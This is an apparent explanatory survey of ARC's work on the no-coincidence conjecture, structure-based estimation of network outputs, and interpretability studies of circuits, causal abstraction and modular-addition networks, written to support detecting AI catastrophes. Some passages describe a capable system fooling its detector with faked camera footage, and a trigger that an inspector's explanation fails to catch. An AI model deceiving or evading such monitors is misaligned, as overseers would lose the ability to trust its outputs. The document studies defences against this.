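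The 99% condition makes the conjecture much weaker, because V can accept any circuit with a visible oddity that might lead to P, such as a mix of gates that differs too much from a random circuit's. Neyman gave a subtler example, in which a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. Only 2^n settings of the scrambled bits end in n zeros, and each violates P with a chance of about 2^(−n), so about 37% of such circuits have P by luck. V may be unable to tell which ones, in which case it has to accept all of them on the advice that the first n bits are unchanged. Most of these circuits lack P, so the advice shows only that P would not be very surprising, not that it is true.

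### Reasons to believe or doubt it

In the comments on Neyman's post, a proponent of the conjecture said that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. A critic in the same comments argued that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than a direct check. Some short statements have only astronomically long proofs, and the critic expected any formal system of heuristic arguments to have similar gaps.

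ARC replied that most unexplained truths are not surprising enough to count. If each of 1,024 possibilities has a 1% chance of showing some pattern, about ten will show it, and nobody should expect a reason for each. The principle applies only when a coincidence is too unlikely to put down to chance, even given the number of places where it could have occurred. The calculation for n = 20 shows that P easily meets this condition. This answers the claim that coincidences are common, but it doesn't establish that every extreme coincidence has a short explanation.

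There is little empirical evidence for the conjecture. ARC generated small reversible Boolean circuits with P and found that the reason was obvious in each case, but nobody knows whether this holds for larger circuits. Neyman thought that the conjecture, if true, was probably unprovable from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has P by luck. Refuting it with an explicit family of counterexamples would also be difficult, because a proof that they all had P would be a short argument that could itself serve as advice. A refutation that showed a counterexample exists without producing one would avoid this problem.

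The 99% figure is somewhat arbitrary. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* showed that, under an additional assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself, although a commenter saw no reason the assumption should hold.

### Random neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, moved the conjecture closer to the systems ARC cares about. They first had to find random networks that behave like random functions, so that a surprising property would rarely occur by chance. In many networks, different inputs produce similar outputs, which makes coincidences much more likely.

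They used an approximation for very wide networks with suitably scaled weights to show that the outputs become nearly independent with depth exactly when the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. ReLU averages about 0.4, so it doesn't meet this condition. If two inputs start with a correlation of 0.5, one ReLU layer raises it to 0.61 and the next to 0.68. If 0.4 is subtracted from each unit's output, the correlation instead falls to 0.43 and then 0.36. The S-shaped function tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, averages zero without adjustment.

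Their version of the conjecture concerns random tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and depth proportional to log n. It replaces P with the property that no input made entirely of 1s and −1s gives an output that is negative in every coordinate. The conditions on the verifier stay the same.

As written, however, this property is not rare. There are 2^n such inputs, and each has a 2^(−n) chance of producing an all-negative output, so on average one input per network does. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have no such input, and a verifier that accepts all of these networks cannot also reject 99% of random networks. Restricting the property to half of the output coordinates would fix this, because about 2^(n/2) inputs would then violate it on average, and a network in which none did would again be an outrageous coincidence.

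Dunbar and Aaronson took no position on whether the conjecture is true. They thought that if it is true, that would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, and if it is false, that would suggest that inscrutable networks are common. They proved a weaker independence result for their networks than other researchers have proved for reversible Boolean circuits, and matching that result may require exponentially wide networks. Their networks are untrained, so proving or disproving the conjecture would not settle whether surprising behaviour has a checkable explanation in a network trained to predict camera footage.

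### Estimating an average from structure

During 2025, ARC organised its research around a more concrete goal, set out in its *Competing with sampling* (2025). The goal is to estimate a given network's average output over random inputs by analysing its structure, at least as accurately as running it on random samples would with the same amount of computing.

Suppose a detector classifies an AI system's output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold. Each holds on one input in a million, and the structure of the system shows that they are independent, so the chance of a catastrophe is (10^(−6))^3 = 10^(−18). Someone who only drew random samples would need about 10^18 of them to see one catastrophe. If they knew the structure, they could estimate the three probabilities separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply them.

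ARC calls the general claim the matching sampling principle. Averaging N random runs of a network gives an expected squared error of v/N, where v is the variance of the output. The principle is that every network architecture has an estimator that does at least this well in time proportional to N runs, when given the parameters and a suitable explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the parameters. To prevent the explanation from containing the answer, ARC adds a second input, the context, and requires the estimator to be accurate on average over random contexts.

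The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it may not assume that behaviour it hasn't examined resembles behaviour it has. Suppose a simple argument gives a network's average output as 0, and the estimator then runs the network on 100 of its 2^n inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2^n, because it would still use 0 as the average over the inputs it hasn't run. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, and the estimator would need that explanation to get the right answer.

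Michael Winer gave a similar example in ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. To estimate whether more numbers below 2^30 have an even or an odd number of prime factors, a mechanistic estimator can treat each number as an independent coin flip. Winer wrote that this independence was unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which he treated as open. Alpöge's proof covers the hypothesis as a special case. The hypothesis guarantees only that the even and odd counts stay about as close as coin flips would, not that the individual values are independent, but this is enough to justify estimating that the difference between the counts is near zero.

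### Results for random networks

The main success so far is with random multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The first layer is easy to analyse. If a ReLU unit computes max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂) and its inputs are independent standard normal variables, its weighted sum has a standard deviation of 5. A known formula then gives the unit's average output without sampling, as 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. An average over 100 samples would typically be off by about 0.3.

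Later layers are harder because their inputs are correlated and no longer normally distributed. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tracked the distribution through the network using cumulants, a series of summary statistics. The first two kinds are means and covariances, and the rest measure departures from a normal distribution. The method starts with the input's cumulants and approximates those of each layer in turn until it reaches the output. Tracking more cumulants gives a better estimate but takes longer.

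For networks of width n with a fixed number of layers, they proved that their best method achieves a mean squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach the same error. The theorem requires random weights, polynomial activation functions and a target error ε² of order 1/n² or less, but in experiments the method also worked with ReLU. At width 256, when both methods used the same amount of arithmetic, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

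The advantage was largest for rare events. With a budget equivalent to 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Sampling with the same budget would almost always produce no such event, giving an estimate of zero.

These networks are untrained, so they contain no learned mechanism to explain. The method describes well what a network does by default, and an explanation of a trained network would have to cover how it departs from that description. Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a random one, using their estimates instead of samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because their guarantees stop holding once the weights are no longer random. ARC had also made partial progress on networks with one wide hidden layer and a trained output layer. In 2026 it launched a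 contest to improve its methods for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes for later rounds, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, described the same task for trained networks as "remarkably hard".

### Building the explanation during training

A short explanation may exist even if nobody can find it. For example, if someone obfuscates a reversible Boolean circuit that has P, the advice can consist of the original circuit, its explanation and the obfuscator's random choices. The verifier repeats the obfuscation and checks that the result matches. Anyone who watched the obfuscation already has this advice, but an inspector who has only the obfuscated circuit cannot feasibly recover it.

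ARC hopes to do the same with training. In the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, an explaining procedure runs alongside the training procedure, has access to the same random choices, and takes about as much time. It records each piece of structure as training adds it to the network, before later changes can obscure it. Running both procedures would roughly double the cost of the network, which ARC considered a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

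The argument that finding explanations is feasible compares the search for an explanation with the search for the network itself. Suppose explanations were always smaller than the networks they explain. Finding an explanation by trying random candidates would then take no longer than finding the network that way. If training instead improves the network through small random changes, the same reasoning applies to each change, provided the explanation needs only an equally small update. ARC thought the argument could probably be extended to gradient descent.

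An explanation can be larger than the model it explains. The rules of the Game of Life fit in about 200 bits, but a regularity in the game might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC answered that a pattern can cause a noticeable regularity only if it appears often, so a search through random grids would find it about as quickly as the model's own simulation does. This argument covers patterns that arise by chance, such as gliders, but it is less clear that it covers a mechanism built up over millions of training steps.

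Nobody has yet made the approach work on a real example. Winer admitted that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which someone finds structure and uses it to improve an estimate. The approach also needs a record of training that goes back far enough. If a developer starts from a network that someone else has already obfuscated, a record of the later training does not contain the key to that obfuscation.

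### ARC's position in 2026

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 and described its programme in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he thought very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than finding the network, which he thought less likely than not. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

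He used the language model GPT-5.6 to illustrate how much remains to be explained. Anyone can measure what share of randomly generated maths problems it solves, but nobody can predict that share by analysing how the model works. Physicists and mathematicians, by contrast, have eventually explained nearly all the surprising results in their fields.

Mechanistic anomaly detection has become a secondary aim at ARC. Winer's overview lists five ingredients: the estimators, tools for finding structure during training, a way to handle real-world data, a definition of good behaviour, and anomaly detection. He labelled only the last optional. The idea had been set aside and still had no well-defined conjecture. He wrote that he could not begin to explain how it would work and did not think anyone else at ARC could either. Christiano still believed that explanations would make it possible to train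 systems on the causes of good-looking results instead of on the results themselves. ARC had spent little time on the idea recently because he expected the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all.

### From an average to a single output

Suppose an estimator calculates that two sensors in the Game of Life fire 200 steps apart in 1% of random grids because of a single glider, and in another 0.01% because of two unrelated gliders. This explains the total of 1.01%, but not which of the two happened in a particular grid. Always answering "single glider" would be right 99% of the time but would miss every coincidence. In the Game of Life, one can check by following the glider across the grid, but ARC has no general definition of the corresponding check for a neural network.

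The plan to estimate the probability of a catastrophe avoids this difficulty only if a detector can recognise catastrophes. ARC acknowledged that a system more capable than the detector might learn to fool it, and treated this as a separate problem. If a detector examines only the vault's footage, even a very accurate estimate of how often it raises an alarm would not measure how often a perfect fake gets past it. Mechanistic anomaly detection would have supplied the missing criterion for telling such fakes from real footage.

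ARC's recent plans also make the third step harder to define. ARC once thought it could treat some facts, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns, as brute regularities that need no explanation. In a reply to the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi's objections in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano wrote that ARC now aims to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation, and to take only facts about the outside data as given. For a network with a trillion parameters, he hoped for a single explanation of roughly the same size, learned during training. But an explanation of everything the predictor does would presumably also cover how it predicts tampered footage, so the check would have to determine which part of the explanation accounts for a particular output.

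The conjecture also promises accuracy only for typical questions. Christiano noted that someone who picks a question that takes n bits to specify may have to supply another n bits of advice along with the explanation. A question about a plan that a system selected from a trillion candidates because its footage looked good is specific in this way. Forty bits are enough to pick one item out of a trillion, so the advice might be short, but someone would have to find it for each suspicious plan.

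## Experiments on whether a trained network has one identifiable mechanism

ARC's approach needs an explanation of a network's normal behaviour so that it can flag outputs the explanation does not cover. If several explanations fit the normal behaviour equally well, the outputs it flags may depend on which explanation it uses. Researchers have therefore tested whether current methods lead to a single explanation in small networks, and have often found more than one.

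A mechanistic explanation consists of an algorithm and the place in the network where it runs. Researchers can't try every algorithm in every part of a network, so they start with either the place or the algorithm. Some first look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then work out what its parts compute. Others first pick an algorithm and then search the network for values that behave like its variables.

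### A small network with several answers

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy example that one can check by hand. The network takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and XORs the values of six components:

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| v₆ | x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0 |

The two copies of x₁ cancel, and so do v₄ and v₅, so the output is always x₂. One can find a circuit by deleting components and checking that the output is still x₂ on all four inputs. Of the 64 possible choices of which components to keep, 16 pass this test.

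Researchers usually prefer small network circuits, but "small" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four standards, and we can count how many of the 16 meet each one:

| Standard | Requirement | Number that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Deleting at least one particular component breaks it | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Deleting any single component breaks it | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Deleting any group of components breaks it | 5 |
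| Cardinally minimal | No smaller network circuit works | 1 |

One of the five subset-minimal circuits is v₁ alone, which copies x₂. The other four combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅ and compute x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂). The network therefore contains two different algorithms for the same output. Only v₁ meets the strictest standard, but v₁ alone does not explain why flipping any one of v₂ through v₅ also flips the network's output.

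After researchers choose a circuit in a network, they still have to interpret it. For example, a network can compute x₁ XOR x₂ with two ReLU units, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). Its output is h₁ − 2h₂, which counts as a 1 if it is above ½.

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In one interpretation, h₁ records whether at least one input is 1, h₂ records whether both are, and the output means "at least one but not both". In another, h₁ counts the ones, the output is 1 if the count is odd, and h₂ is only part of the arithmetic. Both interpretations match every row of the table.

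We can separate the two readings with an intervention, which sets some of a network's internal values by hand, often to the values they take on a different input. Suppose we run the network on 0, 0 but set h₁ to 2, its value on 1, 1. The first reading predicts an output of 1, because h₁ now indicates at least one 1 and h₂ still indicates that they are not both 1. The second predicts 0, because 2 is even. The network outputs 2, which counts as a 1, so the second reading is wrong. The first correctly predicts the output for all six combinations of h₁ and h₂.

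Even so, the first reading has equivalents that no intervention can rule out. We could describe h₁ as recording whether neither input is 1, h₂ as recording whether at least one input is 0, or both, and adjust the final step to match. With the original, that gives four descriptions with different logic gates and identical predictions. An exhaustive search would list them as four algorithms, though most people would probably call them one. A large number of surviving explanations is therefore less of a concern if they differ only in their labels.

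### Fitting almost any algorithm to a network

Researchers who start from an algorithm often use causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables can be matched to parts of the network so that changing a variable and changing the matching part always affect the output in the same way. The matching part can be spread across several units. An alignment map rewrites a layer's values as an equal number of new coordinates, one of which may match the variable. The experimenter replaces that coordinate with its value from another input, converts the coordinates back to the layer's original values, and runs the rest of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

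Most of this work allows only linear maps, which build each new coordinate by adding up fixed multiples of the old values. The definition does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can.
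- Different inputs produce different values in every layer.
- Every layer can take values that lead to any given output.
- The network has enough layers and units to line up with the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The parity of four bits shows roughly why this is true. Suppose a layer of a parity network has a different pattern of values for each of the 16 inputs. To make the network look like a counter, the map can identify the input from the pattern, count the ones among the first three bits, and store the total in one coordinate. If an experimenter changes that total from 2 to 1, the map converts the result into some pattern that makes the rest of the network output the opposite parity, as the counter would. Every test succeeds because the map does the counting, and other maps can make the network look like the XOR chain or a much more roundabout algorithm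 in the same way.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. In their first task, a network received four lists of four numbers and had to output whether the first two lists and the last two were both matching pairs or both mismatched pairs. With linear maps, the accuracy for an algorithm that checks each pair for equality fell substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the information was no longer there in usable form. With a more flexible map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The flexible map also exceeded 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random parameters.

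The second task used language models from the Pythia family. Given a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm picks a name based on the order in which the two appear. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task, but flexible maps could align the algorithm with the smaller models too. For untrained models of every size, the alignment was 100% accurate. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

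Sutter and colleagues could not fit an algorithm that copies the first list and computes the rest in one step. Accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, and further experiments suggested that their map was too small for this algorithm. They also trained a map for the language task on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names. Its accuracy was low, so it had learned facts about particular names instead of a general rule. The same kind of map did well on new sentences with familiar names, so testing on unseen cases can expose some false matches, but only if those cases differ enough from the training cases.

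Requiring the maps to be linear also removes most of the false matches. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task, whereas a flexible eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start of training. This suggests the linear maps reflected something the model had learned. But there is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be, and recommended deciding case by case.

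The same problem arises with the vault. An inspector using a sufficiently flexible map may appear to confirm that the predictor tracks the real diamond when it tracks only what the cameras show, or the other way around.

### Clocks and pizzas

Addition on a clock face is the standard example of networks that give the same answers but apparently use different algorithms. Ten o'clock plus three hours is one o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to do this addition on a clock with 59 hours. They concluded that the networks had learned at least two different methods.

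Both methods place the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The "clock" method adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The "pizza" method takes the midpoint between the two points, which lies in the direction of 15°. Doubling this angle also gives 30°.

The pizza method can't tell pairs of opposite numbers apart. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 add up to 8, while 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre of the circle, which has no direction. With 59 hours, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. A pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when restricted to one circle and 91.4% with three.

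The methods also differ in how strongly they favour the right answer. A network gives every possible answer c a score and outputs the one with the highest score. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers on the circle, the scores for a + b are:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For the correct answer, the clock's score is always 1, while the pizza's score depends on how far apart a and b are. On the 12-hour clock, the pizza's score is about 0.97 for 6 + 7 but 0.26 for 10 + 3, though both sums come to 1. So a test can tell the two methods apart from their scores, but not from their final answers alone.

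Zhong and colleagues used this to classify their networks. They measured how much the correct answer's score varied among sums with the same difference a − b, on a scale where low values indicate the pizza method. The value was 0.17 for a network with constant attention, which always gives both inputs the same weight, and 0.85 for a network that learned its own attention weights. They also compared how the scores respond to small changes in the first and second numbers, which only the pizza method treats symmetrically. The similarity was 99% in the first network and 33% in the second. After they isolated a single circle in the first network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%.

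*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) pointed out that Zhong and colleagues had run one layer on all possible inputs to establish that it doubles the angle, but had not examined how it does so. The paper describes what the layer does as a form of numerical integration.

Two later papers argued that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact form, the remainders after dividing by 3 and 5 are enough to identify any number from 0 to 14. But 59 is prime, so the networks use approximate remainders. For example, one group of units in a pizza network responds to numbers spaced about 59/15, or 3.93, apart, so a unit that is active for 20 is also active for 16 and 24. Other groups have different spacings,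 and only the correct answer fits all of them.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and examined the values that enter the first layer of ReLU units after attention. Each of these values is approximately a wave in a plus a wave in b. If a and b are at angles α and β on the circle, and both waves have the same shift φ, then

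cos(α + φ) + cos(β + φ) = cos φ (cos α + cos β) − sin φ (sin α + sin β).

The unit therefore follows the pizza method, because it depends on a and b only through the two sums in brackets, which are twice the coordinates of the midpoint. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation within a group of units, and the points formed the same disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

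This does not refute the earlier measurements, because Zhong and colleagues compared final scores and how those scores respond to each input, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared one intermediate stage. Two networks can share that stage and still use it differently. Some networks also differed at that stage. When a simpler type of network received the two numbers side by side instead of added together, its values filled four dimensions and formed a torus, the shape of a doughnut's surface.

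A procedure can therefore easily tell the two published networks apart, but researchers still dispute whether the networks use different mechanisms. The dispute has lasted for years, even though the networks have only one attention layer and their task can be stated in one line. For a vault predictor, researchers would have to settle the same question without knowing in advance which algorithms to expect.

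### Classifiers that rely on different cues

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) treated two networks as mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both networks' outputs unchanged, so they didn't have to name the algorithm either network uses. Suppose that, in a set of training photographs, cows always stand on grass and camels always stand on sand. One classifier might rely on the animal and another on the ground, and both would label every training photograph correctly. Putting a cow on sand would change the second classifier's answer but not the first's.

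Lubana and colleagues linked this definition to the networks' parameters. They showed that two trained networks of the same shape have dissimilar mechanisms if they are not linearly connected, meaning that moving in a straight line from one network's parameters to the other's passes through networks that make many more errors.

We have to match up the units of the two networks before drawing the line between them, because networks that differ only in the order of their units compute the same thing. If we swap h₁ and h₂ in the XOR network above, along with their weights, the computation stays the same. But halfway between the original and the swapped version, both units compute max(0, x₁ + x₂ − ½) and the output is never above 0, so the network gets the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) wrong.

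The definition can distinguish the two cow and camel classifiers because they give different answers on some photographs. It cannot distinguish the XOR chain from the counter, since programs that agree on every input respond identically to every change of input. Lubana and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning (training a network further on new data) can leave its reliance on a misleading cue in place. A developer who retrains a suspect network and sees good results therefore can't assume that the old mechanism is gone. The researchers proposed a fine-tuning method that uses the connection between networks to change a chosen mechanism, and studied it on several synthetic datasets.

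### How hard it is to find a network circuit

The toy network's six components have only 64 subsets, but a network with 300 units has about 10⁹⁰. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether better methods could avoid trying every subset. They studied multilayer perceptrons and distinguished local questions, about one input or a known set of inputs, from global questions, about every possible input.

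| Task | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Find a network circuit of limited size that reproduces the output | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count such network circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a limited set of units whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a limited set of units that carries the output over from another input | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a limited set of units that overlaps every network circuit for the behaviour | NP-hard | NP-hard |
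| Check that no small group of units matters | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a quasi-minimal network circuit | Polynomial time | Open |
| Find units that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Polynomial time | Open |

The global version of the first task asks whether some circuit in the network agrees with the full network on every input. This places it in Σ₂ᵖ, a class of problems that includes all of NP and coNP. Checking a proposed circuit means determining whether two networks agree on every input, which is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. The local version can be converted efficiently into a satisfiability problem and given to a SAT solver, but the global version cannot unless Σ₂ᵖ equals NP.

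The #P classes in the table concern counting. Their presence there means that researchers generally cannot count the circuits in a large network that would pass their test. They may find one and have no feasible way to learn whether it is the only one.

A hard problem can become manageable if some part of it stays small. Suppose a network has a million units and the desired network circuit has ten. An algorithm that takes 2¹⁰ × 10⁶ steps needs about a billion, which is easy, but one that takes (10⁶)¹⁰ steps needs 10⁶⁰. Problems with algorithms of the first kind are called fixed-parameter tractable. Adolfi and colleagues gave strong evidence that finding a network circuit of limited size is not fixed-parameter tractable. It stays hard even if the network's depth, its weights, its numbers of inputs and outputs, and the size of the network circuit are all small. Several forms of approximation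 are also hard. However, checking that no small group of units matters becomes tractable if one considers only a short list of candidate units.

Quasi-minimal network circuits are easy to find because only one of their units has to be indispensable. If units are deleted one by one in any fixed order, the output is right at the start and wrong at the end, so at some point deleting one more unit must make it wrong. A binary search finds such a point in about ten tests for 1,024 units. The circuit left just before that deletion works, but it may contain hundreds of superfluous units. By comparison, Hadad and colleagues' method for reaching local minimality can need on the order of a million tests.

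Adolfi and colleagues thought this might explain why practical methods have had mixed results. One automated method tests components one at a time and deletes each one whose removal barely changes the network's behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it probably cannot solve the hard versions of the problem, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These circuits may look right on the test inputs but fail on other inputs.

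These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues agreed this was possible in principle but thought the evidence so far was against it. The results also concern finding small or complete accounts of a behaviour, which a discriminator might not need. In the parity example, reading one value is enough to identify the counter, even if no one has found the smallest set of gates that computes the output.

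### Stricter tests and equivalent explanations

One response to having too many explanations is to demand more of each. Researchers usually check a network circuit on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead required it to stay close to the full network throughout a continuous region around each input. They ran the two side by side and used a verifier, a program that proves limits on what a network can output, to certify the match. On four image tasks, they compared the usual method with the certified one:

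| Images | Sampled network circuits that held up across the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Average time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

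Every certified network circuit remained correct, but certified circuits had a few more components and took much longer to produce than those found by sampling, which took under a second. Many circuits that pass ordinary tests are wrong on inputs very close to the ones they passed on. Current verifiers cannot handle the largest models, so the method works only for fairly small networks.

Hadad and colleagues also varied the values of the components outside the network circuit, instead of fixing them at zero or at their average. A strict version of this idea requires the output to be right whatever values the deleted components take, each varying separately. In the toy network, none of the first five components can then be deleted, because flipping any of them flips the output. Only v₆ is unnecessary, so just one minimal network circuit remains. It contains every other component, including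 those that normally cancel.

A strict standard does not always identify a single circuit. For example, a network might store three copies of a bit, A, B and C, and output the majority value. Any two copies determine the output, whatever the third one is, so the network has three minimal circuits. All three are the same size, and no standard based on accuracy or size can distinguish them.

Another response is to combine several kinds of evidence. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose judging claims about mechanisms along five dimensions instead of by a single score. The work on flexible maps supports this, since a map that scores 100% on familiar names can also succeed on untrained networks, which is a warning sign, and can fail on new names. But Zhong and colleagues already had several kinds of evidence that clocks and pizzas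 differ, all in agreement, and more of it would not have settled whether the difference counts. Barez and colleagues list the relation between interpretation and truth among the field's open problems. Certifying even one claim can also take a great many interventions.

Researchers can also accept that an explanation is unique only up to some equivalence. That is reasonable for the four descriptions of the XOR network, which make the same predictions under every intervention. The papers that unify clocks and pizzas similarly treat the two as equivalent, but at a coarser level.

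This can go wrong in the majority network, whose three explanations are equally good on ordinary inputs. Suppose a trigger corrupts A and B but not C, making the output wrong. An inspector whose explanation is "A and B agree" sees nothing unusual, while one who relies on C and either A or B notices a disagreement. A cautious inspector could check all three explanations and raise an alarm if any fails. In a large network, however, the inspector usually has one explanation and no practical way to list the others.

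## Measurements of how many interventions it takes to establish a mechanism

An inspector who can't list every explanation of a network can still test a specific claim about it, such as "some set of three components carries the answer". Each test is an intervention on one input, and there are far too many inputs to try them all, so the inspector has to decide after testing only some of them. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked out how many tests a claim requires and which claims no number of tests can establish.

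### The nearest mechanism that would make the claim false

In this framework, a mechanism θ is the rule that determines the probability of each next state of a system, given its current state. A claim has the form F(θ) > c, where F is a quantity that depends on the mechanism and c is a threshold. On each trial, the experimenter sets some units, lets the system run and records some of the results. A certificate is a rule for when to stop and declare the claim true. It has error level α if the chance of ever declaring a false claim true is at most α, whatever the mechanism and however long the experiment lasts.

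The difficulty of certifying a claim depends on how closely some false alternative resembles the truth. The information distance measures this:

D*(θ) = max over w of min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′))

- Each a is an action the experimenter can take, meaning a choice of what to set and what to record, and wₐ is the share of trials that use it.
- Pₐ(θ) is the set of probabilities for the action's possible outcomes if the mechanism is θ.
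- θ′ is any mechanism that makes the claim false, or a limit of such mechanisms.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence that one trial gives for θ over θ′. It is zero if both predict the same outcomes with the same probabilities.
- The minimum picks the false mechanism that is hardest to tell from the true one, and the maximum picks the division of trials that best exposes it.

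Suppose an intervention succeeds 90% of the time and the claim is that it succeeds more than 80%. The nearest false mechanism succeeds exactly 80%. A success is 1.125 times as likely under the true mechanism as under the false one, and a failure is half as likely. D* is the average natural logarithm of these ratios, 0.9 × ln 1.125 + 0.1 × ln 0.5, or about 0.037.

If D* is zero, no experiment can certify the claim. Even when the claim is true, every certificate declares it with probability at most α, which an experimenter could match by ignoring the data and guessing. If D* is positive, any certificate that is sure to eventually declare the claim needs at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average. With α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is about 3, so the claim about the 80% threshold takes an average of at least 82 trials, and a claim with D* = 0.01 takes at least about 300.

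He and colleagues also describe a certificate that comes close to this limit. The experimenter compares how well the data fit an average over all mechanisms with how well they fit the best-fitting mechanism that contradicts the claim, and stops when the average fits 1/α times better, or 20 times better for α = 0.05. If the claim is false, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. As α gets smaller, the number of interventions needed approaches the limit, even if the experimenter starts with no knowledge of the mechanism and has to learn which actions are informative.

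### Wide margins and expensive claims

A claim that holds by a wide margin can still take many interventions to certify when F selects one thing and outputs another. The main example is integrated information (φ), which one disputed theory identifies with consciousness. It is a good test case because behaviour does not determine it and researchers can compute it exactly in very small networks.

Computing φ involves considering every way of cutting connections in the network, selecting the cut that does the least damage per connection, and reporting that cut's total damage. Suppose one cut severs three connections and does 0.267 bits of damage, while another severs ten and does 0.889. Both do about 0.089 bits per connection, so a tiny change in one unit determines which cut is selected, and φ jumps between 0.27 and 0.89.

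On the high side of this edge, the claim that φ is above 0.5 holds with about 0.39 bits to spare. But a network just across the edge makes the claim false and produces almost the same data. If h is the distance to the edge, D* is about 0.594h². At h = 0.01, which corresponds to a difference of about half a percentage point in how reliably one unit works, the minimum is about 50,000 trials. In simulations, the certificates took roughly ten times the minimum:

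| Distance to the edge, h | Margin of the claim, in bits | Minimum average number of trials | Median in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.432 | 2,980 | 24,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.400 | 49,800 | 500,000 |
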